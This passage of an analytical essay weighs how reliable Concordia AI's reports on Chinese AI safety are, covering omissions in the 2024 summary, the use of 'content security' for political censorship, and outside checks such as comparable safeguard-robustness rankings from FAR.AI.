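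Other people can also make the case sound stronger than Concordia AI's reports do. In May 2024 the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute separate from the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed Ng and Tse for a podcast also called *The State of AI Safety in China*. Its introduction describes Chinese AI safety and governance as "much more advanced" than people generally appreciate and concludes that international coordination is "quite possible". The 2024 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, published five days later, found no apparent focus on frontier safety among China's top leaders. Both statements can be true, since foreign expectations were low, but the report would still have surprised a listener who had heard only the podcast's introduction.

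In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI's preference for cooperation affects its interpretation more than its facts. The heading of one slide is that China is "simultaneously increasing efforts in both directions", towards development and safety. New research grants and standards elsewhere in the deck give this some support, but the evidence directly below the heading, the science minister's essay and the relaxed rules on generative AI, points mostly towards development.

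The claim of "growing convergence" among the major powers has a similar weakness, because the authors inferred shared views from signatures on documents that required little of the signatories. In both cases they give enough evidence for a careful reader to reach a more cautious conclusion, but readers who skim the headings, as people usually do with a slide deck, will reach the more hopeful one.

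### What the summary leaves out

Concordia AI mostly starts from documents about safety. Anyone looking for signs of safety work will find some in any large country, but indifference is harder to document because a company that ignores a risk seldom writes about it. SemiAnalysis started from every model release it could find, so it could count those with no safety disclosure. Concordia AI's approach can't produce that count.

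Still, the 2024 edition contains many unfavourable findings. The two-slide summary at the front includes only some of them.

| Finding in the main text | In the summary? |
| --- | --- |
| Industry committees work mainly on content and data security | Yes |
| Local policies mainly promote AI development | Yes |
| Only two of eight AI dialogues focus on frontier safety | Yes, but without the comment that gaps remain |
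| Top leaders show no apparent focus on frontier safety | No; leaders are "balancing risk prevention" with interest in large models |
| No new binding rules on frontier AI | No |
| Three laboratories described no tests for frontier risks | No |
| Company practices are largely a black box | No |
| Research on interpreting frontier models is limited | No |
| No poll has a fully representative sample | No |

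The summary reduces 107 slides to nine bullet points, and the findings it omits tend to be unfavourable. The line on the leadership is the most misleading, because "balancing risk prevention" suggests that leaders were paying attention to the report's subject, and the authors had not found that they were. An official who read only the summary would learn about the new papers, declarations and expert drafts, but not that Chinese companies had published little evidence of testing for the risks in question.

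In later publications, Concordia AI has sometimes placed bad news prominently. The key takeaways at the top of *AI Safety in China #24* include CAICT's fairly low ranking of loss of control from AGI and the weak safeguards CAICT found in coding models. In a May 2026 headline, Concordia AI reported that safety against loss of control "stagnates".

Concordia AI's surveys can list the safety groups that exist in China, but they can't show what research people would have done with independent funding. ChinaTalk argues that scarce money determines which kinds of safety work survive there. In the West, a young researcher can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading laboratory considers important. China's largest safety institutions are state-owned or state-backed, and safety is only part of their work. Readers can therefore easily mistake a shortage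 of money for a lack of interest, or the state's priorities for those of Chinese researchers in general.

### Political limits

Chinese law and politics may also affect what Concordia AI writes. The conflict-of-interest statement covers money and professional roles but not political pressure. An organisation under such pressure might be unable to disclose it, so the omission does not show whether Concordia AI faces any.

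The vocabulary of the 2024 edition is more revealing. The text of the slides does not include the words "censorship" or "core socialist values". The report describes TC260's document on generative AI as mainly about "content security" and gives its sample size and pass rate, but leaves out its political category of forbidden material. It says Chinese rules impose "meaningful compliance costs" but says little about what companies spend the money on.

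Matt Sheehan is far more direct about it in *China’s Mythos Moment*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast. He recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the rules and the first approvals. He says companies still spend many staff hours on compliance, the overwhelming majority of them on political content and social issues. As a result, he says, the censorship system works for AI too. Zhou, Ng and Tse would probably not dispute this, but a foreigner new to the subject might take "content security" to mean something like a filter against abuse.

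Concordia AI may use the term "content security" because the report is about frontier risk and the term is a direct translation of the one Chinese officials use. A Beijing organisation would also have good reason to prefer it to "censorship". Either or both of these reasons could explain the wording of the slides. Either way, anyone who wants to understand Chinese AI regulation as a whole needs a second source, such as China Media Project's critique, which puts political control at the centre.

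Concordia AI does publish findings that are unfavorable to Chinese companies. Its risk monitoring platform shows OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Chinese developers on safety. The Cognitive Revolution notes that Concordia AI publishes these results openly online, in Chinese and English, "without apparent difficulty". In September 2026, Gabriel Wagner also wrote an analysis for the newsletter on whether China could safely release its best models openly. The question was political as well as technical, because open release has become part of China's international position on AI.

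These examples show that Concordia AI can criticise companies and question the risks of a policy. They are weaker evidence of whether it could accuse a named leader of neglecting safety, or treat political control of AI as a danger in itself. The 2024 edition came closest to such an accusation when it reported how little the premier's work report and laboratory visit had to do with safety, but it didn't blame anyone for the omission.

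### Critics and outside checks

Little published criticism names Concordia AI. The best-known critics criticize the broader view that China and the West share the same worries. Alex Colville directed his argument about *anquan* at Western observers. Chan complains that "AI safety experts" in general too often assume that China has the same concerns as Americans.

Chan's complaint bears on what Tse told Reuters in September 2026, in a report carried by The Standard. Tse said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Chan writes that the Chinese have a "different set of worries". These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Tse is talking about experts and Chan mostly about policymakers and companies. Tse also concedes a difference in priorities, which can matter more than the agreement. Two governments may both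 accept that AI could escape human control, while one ranks it as its top concern and the other near the bottom.

The lack of direct criticism is not strong evidence that the reports are accurate. A critic would need to read Chinese, understand the technical research and have time to check the sources. The few people who can do this often know one another. *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) thanks Jason Zhou, Jeffrey Ding and Oliver Guest for their comments. Zhou co-wrote the 2024 edition of Concordia AI's report, and Wagner later co-wrote the 2026 edition. Ding recommended the first edition in his newsletter, and Guest co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA. Singer, who also co-wrote that study, is listed with Ng as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

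There is nothing improper about this. Specialists in a small field read each other's drafts, which usually improves them. But when several of them agree, they may be relying on the same documents and conversations. The Carnegie study is a better check than most because it draws on dozens of its own interviews and is frank about how little CnAISDA seemed able to do inside China.

The most independent checks come from people who collect different data. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, has tested how easily users can get round the safeguards of various models. The Cognitive Revolution reports that his results put developers in much the same order as Concordia AI's: OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. The two teams use different methods and are based in different countries, so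 they are unlikely to share a political bias. Their agreement is good support for Concordia AI's broad ranking, though not for the exact scores.

A reader who doesn't know Chinese can compare different translators' versions of the same policy document, such as Concordia AI's and Ding's versions of *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding is an American academic who funds his newsletter through voluntary subscriptions, so he doesn't depend on Chinese clients. The reader can also find the original documents by searching for the Chinese names printed in the 2024 edition, then run them through a translation program.

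Such comparisons can reveal a wrong date, a missing passage or a doubtful translation, but they cannot verify what Concordia AI learns in person, such as the plans of an AIIA committee that has not yet published anything. In those cases, a foreign reader has to trust Concordia AI's account or wait for the document.
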